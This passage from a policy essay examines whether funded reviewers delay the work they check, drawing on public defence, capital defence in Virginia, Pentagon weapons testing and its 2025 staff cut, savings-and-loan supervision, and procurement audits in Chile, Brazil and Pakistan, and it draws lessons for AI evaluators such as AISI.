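| Outcome | Defendants first assigned to private lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of any charge | 80.1% | No clear change |
| Convicted of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11 years | 2.6 years shorter |
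| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 21 points higher |

The murder result is the least certain. Without the adjustments it shrinks to 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The fall in life sentences appears in every version of the analysis. Death sentences were too rare to compare. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association for eight years, but the rota and the court records left him little room to favour it.

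Anderson and Heaton think that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges and so avoid the worst sentences. They interviewed 20 judges and lawyers to find out why private lawyers did this less often, and much of the reason was money. A private lawyer got $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, however long the preparation took. Each full day in court paid another $400, so a lawyer could earn as much from five days of trial as from all the work before it.

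Judges chose the private lawyers and paid them from the court's budget, and some of these lawyers thought judges preferred colleagues who moved cases along. Public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs with investigators and social workers, and had their own fund for hiring experts. They visited clients repeatedly, partly so that clients would trust them enough for them to recommend a plea, whereas one private lawyer considered time with clients overrated.

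Pay may also explain why public defenders had a smaller advantage in federal courts, which pay appointed lawyers by the hour. Radha Iyengar found that public defenders' clients received federal sentences that were 16% shorter, compared with 31% in Philadelphia, although the federal cases were also less serious.

The better-funded defence in Philadelphia probably saved trial time. If all the additional pleas replaced trials, there were 21 fewer trials for every 100 defendants. The true number may be lower, because prosecutors might otherwise have dropped some of those cases. Anderson and Heaton estimated effects on verdicts, pleas and sentences, but not on how long cases took, and the extra preparation could have lengthened the time from arrest to verdict in some cases. Prosecutors won a conviction of some kind just as often, but sentences were lighter.

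### Death sentences in Virginia

Funding the defence seems to have had a much larger effect on the death penalty. An American capital trial has two stages. If the defendant is convicted, the court hears more evidence and decides between death and a lesser sentence, which is now almost always life without parole. *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?* (Steiker and Steiker, 2012) describes how specialist defence lawyers came to concentrate on the second stage, where they present evidence about the defendant's background and character.

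Defending a capital case takes a lot of work. Anderson and Heaton cite figures for federal cases from 1998 to 2004 in which the defendant could have faced execution. Defence lawyers spent a median of 436 hours on a case when prosecutors did not have permission to seek the death penalty, and 2,014 hours when they did. The lawyers cost about $42,000 and $274,000 respectively. Steiker and Steiker think costs like these led some prosecutors to stop seeking death sentences.

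Virginia used to appoint private lawyers to defend capital cases for very low fees. In 2002 or 2004 (accounts differ), it opened four regional offices whose lawyers and investigators worked only on these cases. The law professor Brandon Garrett compared 20 capital trials from 1996 to 2004 with those that followed. *The Decline of the Virginia (and American) Death Penalty* (Garrett, 2017) reports that the average length of the proceedings doubled to four days. According to *Virginia study*, a news report on his research, the defence called an average of 15 witnesses instead of five, while the prosecution still called 11.

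According to the University of Virginia's *Study: Improved Lawyering Behind Virginia's Vanishing Death Penalty*, Garrett found 21 capital sentencing hearings from 2005 onwards, 11 of which ended in a life sentence. Virginia's courts imposed no death sentences after 2011, and the state abolished the death penalty in 2021. The head of the state's public defence commission said that the capital defenders had "worked themselves out of a job", according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *How Capital Defenders Helped End Virginia's Death Penalty*.

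Each contested case took longer, but the fall in the number of death sentences mattered more. Garrett concluded that better lawyers reduced death sentences both by negotiating pleas and by performing better at trial, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Studies Explaining Virginia's Disappearing Death Penalty*.

But death sentences fell across the country, and the decline began before Virginia opened its offices. The Marshall Project's *What's Behind the Decline in the Death Penalty?* (2017) lists several other possible causes. Murders fell, and more states offered life without parole as an alternative. DNA tests had shown that courts sometimes convicted innocent people, and voters in some cities replaced prosecutors who favoured the death penalty.

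Garrett and two colleagues tested the first of these explanations nationally. They found no link between murder rates and the decline in death sentences, except for murders of white victims, he wrote on Oxford Law Blogs (2021). In a separate analysis of the states, he and Ankur Desai found that defence lawyers had a strong effect. But his book *End of Its Rope* also names the fall in murders and the availability of life without parole among several connected causes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

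Virginia abolished parole for crimes committed from 1995, several years before it opened the offices, so life without parole can't easily explain the timing there. The change could still have contributed, because jurors may have taken time to learn that a life sentence now meant life.

*The Decline of the Virginia (and American) Death Penalty* notes that death sentences fell in North Carolina, which had a similar defence office, much as they did in Virginia, but stayed fairly stable in Florida, which had no statewide office. This comparison overstates the offices' effect, because the three states also had different sentencing rules. One juror could prevent a death sentence in Virginia and North Carolina, while until 2016 a Florida judge could impose one when only seven of the 12 jurors recommended it. States may also be more willing to pay for a good capital defence when support for executions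 is already weakening. Virginia's offices very likely sped up the decline, but the evidence does not show by how much.

### The lawyers Congress stopped paying

Defence lawyers also delay executions. For most of American history, the state executed prisoners within weeks or months of sentencing. By 2012 the wait was years or decades in the states that still carried out executions, and California alone had more than 700 people on death row. Steiker and Steiker attribute the longer wait mainly to the rules the Supreme Court began to impose in the 1970s and the many appeals these made possible.

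From 1988 the federal government funded about 20 "resource centres", which represented prisoners on death row or helped the private lawyers who did. The centres cost about $20 million a year. Critics in Congress complained that they existed to obstruct executions. Congress ended their federal funding in 1996, and most of them closed.

If the centres had been a major cause of delay, executions should have become quicker once they closed. The number of executions did rise, from 31 in 1994 to 74 in 1997 and 98 in 1999, but it had already reached 56 in 1995, before the money stopped. In April 1996 Congress also passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which restricted appeals to federal courts. The closures and the new law came so close together that their effects on the number of executions can't be separated.

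The average wait for execution also did not fall after the 1996 law. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, prisoners executed in 1995 had spent an average of 134 months under sentence of death, and those executed in 1999 had spent 143. This comparison is weak evidence, because many of those executed in 1999 had finished much of their litigation before 1996. The law also created delays. Steiker and Steiker describe courts spending the next 15 years working out which appeals they were still allowed to hear.

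A shortage of defence lawyers can cause delay. In 2008 a California state commission reported that prisoners newly sentenced to death waited three to five years for a lawyer to handle their first appeal, which could not go ahead without one. Paying for more lawyers would have shortened that wait, just as hiring more reviewers shortened the wait for drug approval.

### Advice that shortens cases

The best-known evidence that legal help can speed up a case comes from immigration courts. The US government doesn't generally pay for lawyers there, but since 2003 it has funded sessions that explain the law to people in detention. The Vera Institute of Justice, which managed the programme, found in 2008 that participants' cases finished an average of 13 days sooner than those of detained people without access to it. In a 2012 analysis, the Justice Department put the difference at 12 days. People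 who learned that they had no case could accept deportation sooner, and the rest wasted fewer hearings.

In 2018, however, the department reported that participants stayed in detention about a month longer than others. Vera disputed the method. People who spend longer in detention have more chances to attend a session, so the comparison could make the programme look slow even if it saved time. Vera's own comparison was not randomised either, and Vera had an interest in the result. A modest time saving is plausible, but these studies don't establish one.

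Switzerland went further in a Zurich trial that began in 2014, giving asylum seekers a free lawyer from the start of the process. Its migration authority found that cases took 39% less time than under the ordinary procedure and that the appeal rate was about a third lower. The trial also put officials, lawyers and interpreters in one place and set short deadlines, so the lawyers may not have caused the whole improvement. But they may have made the deadlines workable, because asylum seekers who are properly advised have less reason to appeal.

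A reform in Israel gives stronger evidence about criminal cases. The government extended free legal representation to arrested suspects, one region at a time. *The Economics of Rights* (Ater, Givati and Rigbi, 2017) compared regions before and after the reform. Suspects spent less time under arrest and were less likely to face charges. Individual cases therefore moved faster, but the police also made fewer arrests, and crime rose. A study of only the length of arrests would have missed this larger effect.

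### Can a paid defence prop up a harsh system?

Some also argue that paying for the defence helps governments punish more people. Voters and judges may accept a severe penalty because the defendant had a lawyer and the court followed elaborate rules. If the lawyer was badly paid and the rules made little difference, the defendant gained almost nothing, but the punishment looks fair. Pressure for reform then weakens, and the system can continue or grow.

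Carol and Jordan Steiker made a version of this argument in 1995 about the Supreme Court's regulation of the death penalty. They thought the Court's rules looked strict but barely restricted the states, and that this reassuring appearance helped to explain why death sentences and executions were rising. Both fell sharply from 2000. In their 2012 article, they still thought regulation had made the death penalty look more legitimate. But they concluded that the costs, delays and specialist lawyers it had produced were by then weakening the death penalty far more than this apparent legitimacy was supporting it.

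Butler applies the argument to criminal justice as a whole. The American imprisonment rate rose from about 126 per 100,000 people in 1960 to 504 in 2008. He blames mainly the war on drugs and tough sentencing laws, and does not claim that *Gideon* caused the rise. But he argues that the right to a lawyer made the results look impartial and reduced political resistance to them.

He also doubts that better lawyers would change much. In a later essay for Inquest, he notes that in the most favourable evidence, better defenders cut sentences by 24%, and that American justice would still be the harshest in the world if every sentence fell by that much. The arithmetic supports him, since a 24% cut would bring the 2008 imprisonment rate down to about 383, still three times the 1960 rate. But this shows only that better lawyers could not undo the rise by themselves. They might be unable to legitimise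 the system at all.

The timing gives Butler's argument little support. By his own figures, the imprisonment rate for Black Americans fell slightly between 1960 and 1970, and he dates the great increase to about two decades after *Gideon*. *Gideon* may have had a delayed effect, but so much else changed in those decades that a national trend can't show it.

A comparison between states would be more useful. Mayeux's *What Gideon Did* notes that constitutional theorists often see *Gideon* as imposing an existing consensus on a few outlier states. If Butler is right, those states should have become harsher after 1963 than similar states that already provided lawyers, after adjusting for crime. Researchers could also describe a severe sentencing law to a random sample of voters and tell half of them that every defendant gets a well-funded lawyer. Greater support for the law in that half would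 be evidence for the argument.

The argument would be weaker if places that spent more on defence then punished fewer people or repealed harsh laws. Virginia used the death penalty less and repealed it, and arrests fell in Israel. The Philadelphia results can't settle the question, because some defendants can get lighter sentences even while laws become harsher for everyone.

The argument also depends on the defence being weak. A lawyer who earns $2,000 for preparing a murder case makes the trial look fair without hindering the prosecution much. Virginia's capital defence offices made death sentences slower and harder to obtain. The Steikers' early work and their later revision may both be right if a little funding mostly adds legitimacy and a lot of it adds real opposition.

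### Evaluators cannot demand a trial

A defender can slow a prosecution because the state can't punish anyone without a guilty plea or a trial. Even a defender who rarely goes to trial can use the right to one when bargaining. AI evaluators such as AISI have no equivalent power, and neither do weapons testers without a veto.

A government could create something close to plea bargaining for AI review. Suppose the law let an evaluator insist on a 12-week review of any new model, and the evaluator offered to finish in three weeks if the developer first fixed certain faults. The developer would save nine weeks by agreeing. Most reviews might then be short, as most prosecutions end in pleas, but only because the evaluator could insist on the long one. An evaluator with enough staff for only one long review a year could not credibly threaten five developers with a long review.

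A defendant in jail suffers while the case drags on and may plead guilty to get out. In AI, by contrast, delay would mostly hurt the company under review, which would strengthen the evaluator's bargaining position. But an evaluator has no client to tell it when a deal is good enough, so it might hold out for too much, or accept too little to avoid a fight with a powerful company.

Other features of capital defence carry over to AI evaluation without requiring legal power. Capital defence lawyers train each other and share arguments, which let them challenge lethal injection procedures in nearly every state with the death penalty. These challenges forced several states to reconsider or redesign their procedures, even though the Supreme Court rejected one against Kentucky's in 2008. AI evaluators can likewise reuse an attack that worked on one company's model against another's. They could also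 help by telling developers which faults matter while those faults are still easy to fix.

Funded review could also make AI development seem more legitimate, and some critics already say that evaluations shield developers from criticism. The evidence from criminal defence suggests that this risk is greatest when the evaluator has too little money or access to find much. Paying for a stronger evaluator would reduce the risk, but the funding might not last. Congress stopped paying for the resource centres because it thought they were obstructing executions, and a government that wants AI developers to move quickly could likewise stop funding an evaluator that delays them.

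## Does independent testing delay weapons programmes?

The US Defense Department also employs critics of its own work in the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks whether new weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

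The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The office is separate from the parts of the army, navy and air force that develop weapons and run the tests, so it reviews their work as an outsider. But it belongs to the same department, and the Secretary can cut its staff.

### Power over the tests

The testing office must approve the test plan before a weapon on its oversight list can start operational testing, according to *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). After the tests, the office reports on whether they were adequate and whether the weapon is effective. A major programme also can't go beyond a small first production run until operational testing is complete, according to a Department of Defense budget document.

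The testing requirement can hold up a weapon, but a weapon meets it by finishing the tests, even with poor results. Other officials decide whether to buy the weapon, and they can find ways around the requirement. The Patriot PAC-3, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, missed some of its main performance requirements in 2002. *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), records that the army put off the decision on full production and kept buying missiles in two-year batches. In March 2014 a new Marine Corps radar went into its first production run although DOT&E had not approved its overall test plan.

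The office seldom rejects a test plan outright. In fiscal years 2010–14 it approved 620 and rejected 14. These figures understate its influence, because most of the bargaining takes place before the formal decision. Military officials complained to GAO about how long approval could take, and about senior testers rejecting plans that their own staff had accepted.

Like AISI, the office reports what it finds and leaves the decision to others, but it has more power because the law requires major programmes to undergo the tests. Weapons take many years to develop, so the causes of their delays are more useful here than the length, which is a poor guide to how long an AI review would take.

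### What made programmes late

Programme managers have often blamed testers for delays. In 2011 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ashton Carter, had an independent team look into the complaint, while the testing office examined 40 programmes that had run well behind schedule. *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (Department of Defense, 2011) presents both sets of results. Carter's team, which relied on interviews with senior officials, found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned costs or delays.

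The testing office counted the causes of each delay, and a programme could have several. *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*, by the office's director, J. Michael Gilmore, extended the sample to 67 programmes that were late or far over budget. The 2014 study covered 115.

| Study | Programmes | Faults found in testing contributed to delay | Problems running the tests contributed to delay |
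|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, June 2011 | 40 | 37 | 7 |
| Gilmore, December 2011 | 67 | 56 | 8 |
| DOT&E, August 2014 | 115 | 87 | 26 |

The three results are not independent because their samples overlap. Delays in the 2014 study ranged from six months to 15 years, and the median in its tables was three years. Funding, scheduling or management problems affected 72 of the 115 programmes, and manufacturing or software problems affected 61.

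Problems running a test often arose because equipment was unavailable. The navy had 16 of the 26 cases, many of them caused by the lack of a ship, a target or the weapon itself. Money for the missing equipment might solve this, but more examiners would not, just as they would not solve an AI evaluator's shortage of computing power.

The testing office had a stake in these results. Inside Defense reported that the 2014 study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The office also had to judge what caused each delay. In Gilmore's sample, one army computer system was late only because the unit due to test it had deployed. The 2014 study lists a second cause for that system's delay, so the office could report that running a test was never the sole reason for a delay.

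A bigger weakness is that the 2014 study included only late programmes. It can't show how often testing delays programmes in general, or how much sooner weapons would arrive without the office. Some of the delays also made little difference to the troops. The decision on full production of the Reaper drone came more than seven years late, but deliveries of the aircraft were unaffected. None of the study's five categories specifically covers time lost arguing over a test plan.

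For its 2015 review, GAO asked military officials which programmes had had significant disputes with the testing office. They named 42 of the 454 programmes the office had overseen in five years. The officials had no obvious reason to protect the testers, so the low number is fairly good evidence that serious disputes were uncommon.

GAO then examined ten of the most serious disputes and judged that the testers had valid concerns in all of them. Three had, or could have had, a large effect on cost or schedule:

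| Programme | What the testers wanted | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* | An underwater explosion near the ship, to test its resistance to shock before its first deployment | Deployment one to six months later |
| New version of a navy destroyer | A crewless ship on which to test defences against incoming missiles | $320–470 million, of which the navy might recover about $230 million |
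| F-35 fighter | Better equipment for simulating enemy radar and other threats | About $491 million, from outside the F-35's budget |

The navy first proposed to test the next carrier instead, which would have delayed the shock test by five to seven years. The other two disputes were mainly about money.

Effects in the remaining seven cases were smaller or had mixed causes. A new combat helmet ran about 12 months late, and programme officials partly blamed the office's new testing standard. The testers replied that most of the delay came from extra tests the programme had chosen to run and from manufacturing problems. The helmet had failed against small-arms fire after the manufacturer changed how it was made. In another case, the testers helped the army deploy a fingerprint database on schedule after several failed attempts.

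### Testing time and repair time

Planning tests, waiting for equipment and running the tests can delay a weapon, but fixing the faults that the tests find usually delays it more. The 2011 memorandum says that faults caused much longer delays than testing did, although it gives no figures.

The draft case histories in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018) show how long repairs can take. Developers of Spider, a networked landmine system, had checked that it met its technical requirements but had paid little attention to whether soldiers could operate it. It did badly in operational tests in 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2010. The army improved the software and training, and Spider passed in November 2012, but full production was seven years late.

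The THAAD missile defence system lost time both to fixing the missile and to problems with the tests themselves. Early in development, it failed six interception tests in a row, each for a different reason, and testing stopped for five years while engineers redesigned the missile. Years later, two faulty targets prevented flight tests in 2008 and 2009.

Testing time should be attributed to the reviewer, unless the developer would have run the tests anyway. This exception excludes 38 of the 87 programmes with faults in the 2014 study, because their faults appeared only in "developmental" tests, which contractors, laboratories and the military run while they are still designing the weapon. In the other 49 programmes, or 43% of the sample, operational testing found a fault that contributed to the delay. The military would presumably have found some of those faults without the office.

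Repair time is harder to attribute to testing, because the test did not create the fault. Suppose a test takes three months and finds a fault that takes 12 months to repair, so the weapon reaches the troops 15 months late. Without the test, the troops would have received the weapon immediately, discovered the fault after six months and waited another 18 months for the repair, because the factory would already have built hundreds of weapons that needed changing. They would have had a working weapon after 24 months. The test therefore delayed the first delivery by 15 months but gave the troops a working weapon nine months sooner.

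If the fault was so minor that the army would never have repaired it, the review caused all 15 months of delay and gained little. Military officials told GAO that some of the tests the office wanted were excessive, and the reviewer could fairly be blamed for a repair that troops did not need. That criticism would not apply to a serious fault that the developer already knew about. DOT&E has complained that many programmes enter operational testing with significant problems that earlier tests had found but nobody had fixed.

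So many programmes had faults that cutting testing time would have left most of the causes of delay in place. But this doesn't prove that testing saved time overall, because neither the Pentagon's studies nor GAO's review estimated when troops would have had working weapons without the testing office.

An AI evaluator might be responsible for more of the time spent on repairs than a weapons tester is. An army suffers when its weapon fails, so it has a strong reason to repair serious faults eventually. An AI developer may lose little if its model helps a criminal attack somebody else, so without the evaluator it might never make the repair. The review would then slow the developer down but make people outside the company safer.

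Reviewers can reduce repair time by starting earlier. Operational tests come late in development, when the programme has little money left and may already have begun production. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the planning stage and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

### The 2025 staff cut

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. According to the memorandum, an internal review had found redundant work, not required by law, that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. Hegseth expected the reorganization to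 save more than $300 million a year.

The office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross put the budget cut at almost 80%. They objected that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cut or the claimed savings, and argued that it was breaking a later law that requires it to request enough money for the office to do its job.

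The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cut saves. This could well be true, because repairs are expensive once a weapon is in production, while testing is cheap. Gilmore found that operational testing added an average of 0.65% to a programme's cost. But the prediction holds only if the lost staff would have caught faults that the remaining staff will miss, and it is too early to tell whether that is the case.

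The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the staff cut does not explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six. Staff told GAO that they had been assigned programmes outside their expertise, and they lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months.

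Many newer weapons were not on the list. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a fast-track scheme, and its staff warned that the armed forces could use the scheme to avoid testing. The reorganisation also abolished the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and created new units for cyber and space. Military Times' account of the audit gives no separate figure for AI-enabled weapons, so the effect on their testing is unclear.

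There is little sign so far that weapons programmes have sped up since the cut, as they should have if testers had been the main cause of delay. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) describes GAO findings from about a year after the cut. The army's second battery of Dark Eagle hypersonic missiles had slipped from late fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2028, partly because production problems had delayed the tests. A short-range air defence programme was also late, and none of its critical technologies was fully mature.

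Two programmes are weak evidence, and a year is a short time in weapons development. Any later improvement would also be hard to attribute to the cut, because Hegseth announced an overhaul of the whole acquisition system in November 2025. The cut could even slow some of the programmes still on the list, because the office must approve their test plans and now has fewer people to read them.

GAO's audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but Military Times notes that it did not confirm any case. Outsiders are now less likely to learn of one, because by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon's testing office had removed its annual reports from its public website. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to compile a list of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps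 public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

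## Does the prospect of inspection slow organisations down?

The Pentagon cut its testing office too recently for anyone to know how the loss of reviewers affected its weapons. But an American regulator of savings institutions lost nearly all of its field supervisors in 1983, and economists have since studied how the institutions responded. Supervision mostly worked through what lenders expected the supervisors to find. Lenders were not waiting for decisions, because the supervisors did not approve individual loans.

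An organisation that expects an inspection may hold work back or prepare more thoroughly, but it may also switch to a method that gets less scrutiny, which can speed up its work.

### Two supervisors for 500 lenders

Savings and loan associations are American institutions that take deposits and traditionally lend to home buyers. In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, at a few months' notice, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 institutions. Later in the decade, the normal maximum was three institutions per supervisor. Supervision took about two years to recover.

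Supervisors usually pay most attention to the riskiest lenders, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of supervision. Here the staff left for reasons unrelated to the lenders' condition. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered institutions in the district with those elsewhere in the country, before and after the move. Both groups had to follow the same federal rules.

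Congress had recently given savings institutions more freedom to lend for commercial property and construction, which most of their managers knew little about. Before the move, these riskier investments had followed similar trends in the district that lost its supervisors and elsewhere. A draft of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), estimates that their share of assets then rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in that district, after adjusting for the local economy and the lenders' finances. By the end of 1985 the gap was more than 7 points. The district's institutions also grew 15–21% more than the others.

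Supervision had therefore been slowing these lenders down, but much of what it had prevented was dangerous. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, rose slightly relative to their assets, only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets, at a time when the average institution reported capital of only about 3.5% of assets.

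Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30%. That implies about 24 more failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is less certain than the others because it assumes that risky investments led to failure as often in this district as elsewhere. Failures there also cost the fund at least 30 percentage points more, as a share of the institution's assets, than failures in other districts, partly because insolvent institutions stayed open longer.

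Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil, which could have driven property lending regardless of supervision. But similar commercial banks in the district, under a different supervisor, did not increase their risky lending in the same way. The effect also appears when Arkansas is compared with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil.

In early 1986 the regulator brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, and the additional risk-taking stopped. The halt is weaker evidence than the original increase, because oil prices collapsed at about the same time and may have discouraged property lending anyway.

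An AI developer might respond less strongly to losing its evaluator. The savings institutions' supervisors could press a board to correct a problem, and the regulator could issue legal orders, whereas AISI can only report what it finds. Savings institutions also had an unusual reason to take risks. Because the government insured their deposits, the insurance fund took much of the loss if an institution failed, while the owners kept the profits if a risky loan paid off. AI developers are in a similar position to the extent that their models harm people who can't get compensation from them.

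### The method with fewer checks

Chile's government wanted public bodies to buy through open auctions rather than choose a supplier themselves. Audits had the opposite effect.

In 2011 and 2012 the national comptroller used a secret score to help decide which bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cut-off were 16–19 percentage points more likely to be audited than similar ones just below it. None of the bodies knew the score existed. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared the two groups. In bodies just above the cut-off, the share of spending made through auctions was 7–9 percentage points lower, and the share made through contracts awarded directly to a supplier was 6–8 points higher. Over half of the increase in direct contracts relied on an exemption for emergencies, which is easy to abuse.

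Being above the cut-off changed whether an audit took place in fewer than one case in five, so the effect of an audit on the bodies that had one must have been larger than the effect of being above the cut-off. Scaling up the results to account for this gives a drop of 38–49 percentage points in the auction share, but this estimate is very imprecise.

The audits covered purchases from earlier years, so buyers were changing how they made new ones. To find out why, Gerardino and colleagues had the comptroller record every check in a separate set of audits covering 105 contracts. Auditors made an average of 51 checks on an auction and 19 on a direct contract. They found 4.5 infractions per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, or about 9% of checks in both cases. Auctions had more infractions because they gave auditors more steps to check, not because buyers were more careless. Auctions were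 also twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation.

Legal penalties for such infractions were rare, but buyers still had reason to worry. Of 213 procurement officers who answered a survey, 73% considered the consequences at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. They expected reprimands and damage to their careers. Only 27% of the officers invited took part, although they resembled the rest in experience and sex.

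The audits took up little of the officers' time, with a median of five hours each. Fewer than 4% of officers said that an audit had ever delayed them enough to need an emergency contract. Total spending did not fall. Audits may have sped up some purchases, because a direct contract needs no bidding period, but Gerardino and colleagues did not measure this.

The harm was to competition, because suppliers that had not sold to a public body before were less likely to win its contracts. Prices rose by 10–15% for a small group of products whose units were easy to compare and which had moved furthest away from auctions. These products are too unusual to show what happened to prices in general.

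The shift away from auctions was about half as large in the second year. Some bodies in the comparison group had their own audits by then, and others may have heard from colleagues what auditors looked for.

David-Barrett and Fazekas (2018), in *Anti-corruption interventions in development aid*, found that buyers also moved towards non-competitive procedures after an anti-corruption reform of purchasing with development aid. Use of these procedures rose from 7.3% to 9.6%, and the share of those purchases with only one bidder rose from 67% to 81%. The researchers suggest that the reform's overall effect may have been close to zero.

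AI developers could avoid scrutiny in similar ways. If a new model needed far more paperwork than an update to an old one, they would have a reason to describe new models as updates. If only public releases needed review, they might keep more models for internal use. A count of new releases would then fall even if development had not slowed.

### Buying less, and buying elsewhere

Since 2003 Brazil has used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money, so researchers can compare similar places with and without an audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, by Avis, Ferraz and Finan, found that an audit reduced later corruption by 8%.

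In *The Dark Side of the Contract*, Lichand and Fernandes (2019) examined what else changed after audits, using government contracts in the state of São Paulo from 2011 to 2015. Spending on a contract was up to 29% lower when the municipality had been audited but the supplier had not, and up to 23% higher when the supplier had worked in an audited municipality but the municipality now buying from it had never been audited. Some suppliers had evidently taken their business to places where officials were less worried about audits.

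Audits made over-billing about 6% less likely locally, but it moved with the suppliers. Once Lichand and Fernandes included the contracts that suppliers signed elsewhere, over-billing became 0.65% more likely, which is practically no change. A reviewer that covers only some organisations can therefore seem to have reduced an activity that has just moved. The same could happen if one country reviewed AI models strictly and developers launched them elsewhere.

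Officials may have bought less because they feared auditors would treat honest mistakes as corruption, or because the corrupt ones had lost their main reason to do the tedious work of buying. A separate training programme, also assigned at random, offers a partial test. Trained officials made fewer billing mistakes without spending less on new contracts, and suppliers leaving audited areas were less able to expand in places with trained staff. This suggests fear of mistakes was part of the explanation. But audits also increased over-billing in existing contracts, especially where officials had received training. Some trained officials may have learned which contracts auditors were less likely to question.

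The effects on public services are disputed. DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* discusses a 2016 paper in which Lichand, Marcos Lopes and Marcelo Medeiros raised the possibility that fighting corruption could harm health care. In the 2019 paper, areas within 75 kilometres of a recent audit had lower immunisation coverage, fewer hospital beds per person and more preventable deaths. Programmes that did not depend on purchases had no comparable fall in spending.

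But Ramos, Nichter and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Anti-Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality*, studied audits of 1,949 Brazilian municipalities between 2003 and 2015 and found that the audits improved the survival of young children. The two results may differ because a nearby audit only frightens officials, while officials whose own municipality is audited also learn what to fix. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, though, so the harm to health is not well established.

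Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2021) found in *Audits and Government Hiring Practices* that audited municipalities employed fewer people to provide the same level of services and relied more on merit when hiring. If the saving is real, review made these municipalities more efficient.

### Permission to buy stationery

In Punjab, Pakistan, officials who bought everyday supplies for government offices needed monitors to approve their spending, so the monitors could hold up purchases directly. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 600 of these officials in 26 districts. The researchers randomly gave some officials more authority to spend without the monitors' approval, some a financial reward for good performance, and some both. The rest continued as before.

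Giving officials more authority, without financial rewards, reduced the prices they paid by 9%, and the quality of the goods did not fall. The saving was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Sellers may charge more when they expect to be paid late, which would explain part of the difference. Financial rewards had little effect except where the monitor approved purchases promptly. An official can do little to earn a bonus for good buying if someone else decides when the purchase goes through.

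VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, concludes that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends rigorous audits afterwards. It also notes that officials with more freedom might be less honest in the long run, because the job could attract people who want to abuse it. An experiment on officials already in the job can't rule that out.

Checking afterwards is sensible for stationery, because if an official overpays for paper, the government loses only a little money and can discipline the official later. It is less suitable for an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid, or for one that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies. Still, the experiment suggests that requiring approval first can cause delays when the reviewer has no reason to hurry. More monitors would have helped only if the existing ones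 were late because they had too much work.

### Outcomes and procedure

A reviewer can check outcomes, such as whether a loan is likely to be repaid or how much soot comes out of a chimney. A reviewer can also check procedure, such as whether the organisation collected the right number of quotes or filled in the right form.

The regulator of the American savings institutions employed examiners, who checked financial reports for breaches of the rules but had no authority to question the value of a loan. It had separate supervisors, who judged whether a lender was sound. The move to Dallas removed almost all of the field supervisors but fewer of the examiners, and risky lending still grew. Restraining the lenders therefore seems to have depended on staff who could judge the loans. The evidence is incomplete, because examinations also fell by 28% and most of those that remained took less than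 a day. But a purely procedural check would probably have missed the problem, since the lenders' reported capital was improving.

Organisations that fear a reviewer will first give up the work most likely to get them into trouble. When reviewers check outcomes, that tends to be the most harmful work. In Gujarat, where auditors measured pollution itself, the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. When reviewers check procedures, the work most likely to cause trouble is whatever has the most steps, so Chilean buyers gave up auctions. Brazil's auditors checked both, visiting building sites and clinics as well as reading documents, but officials still seem to have feared the document checks.

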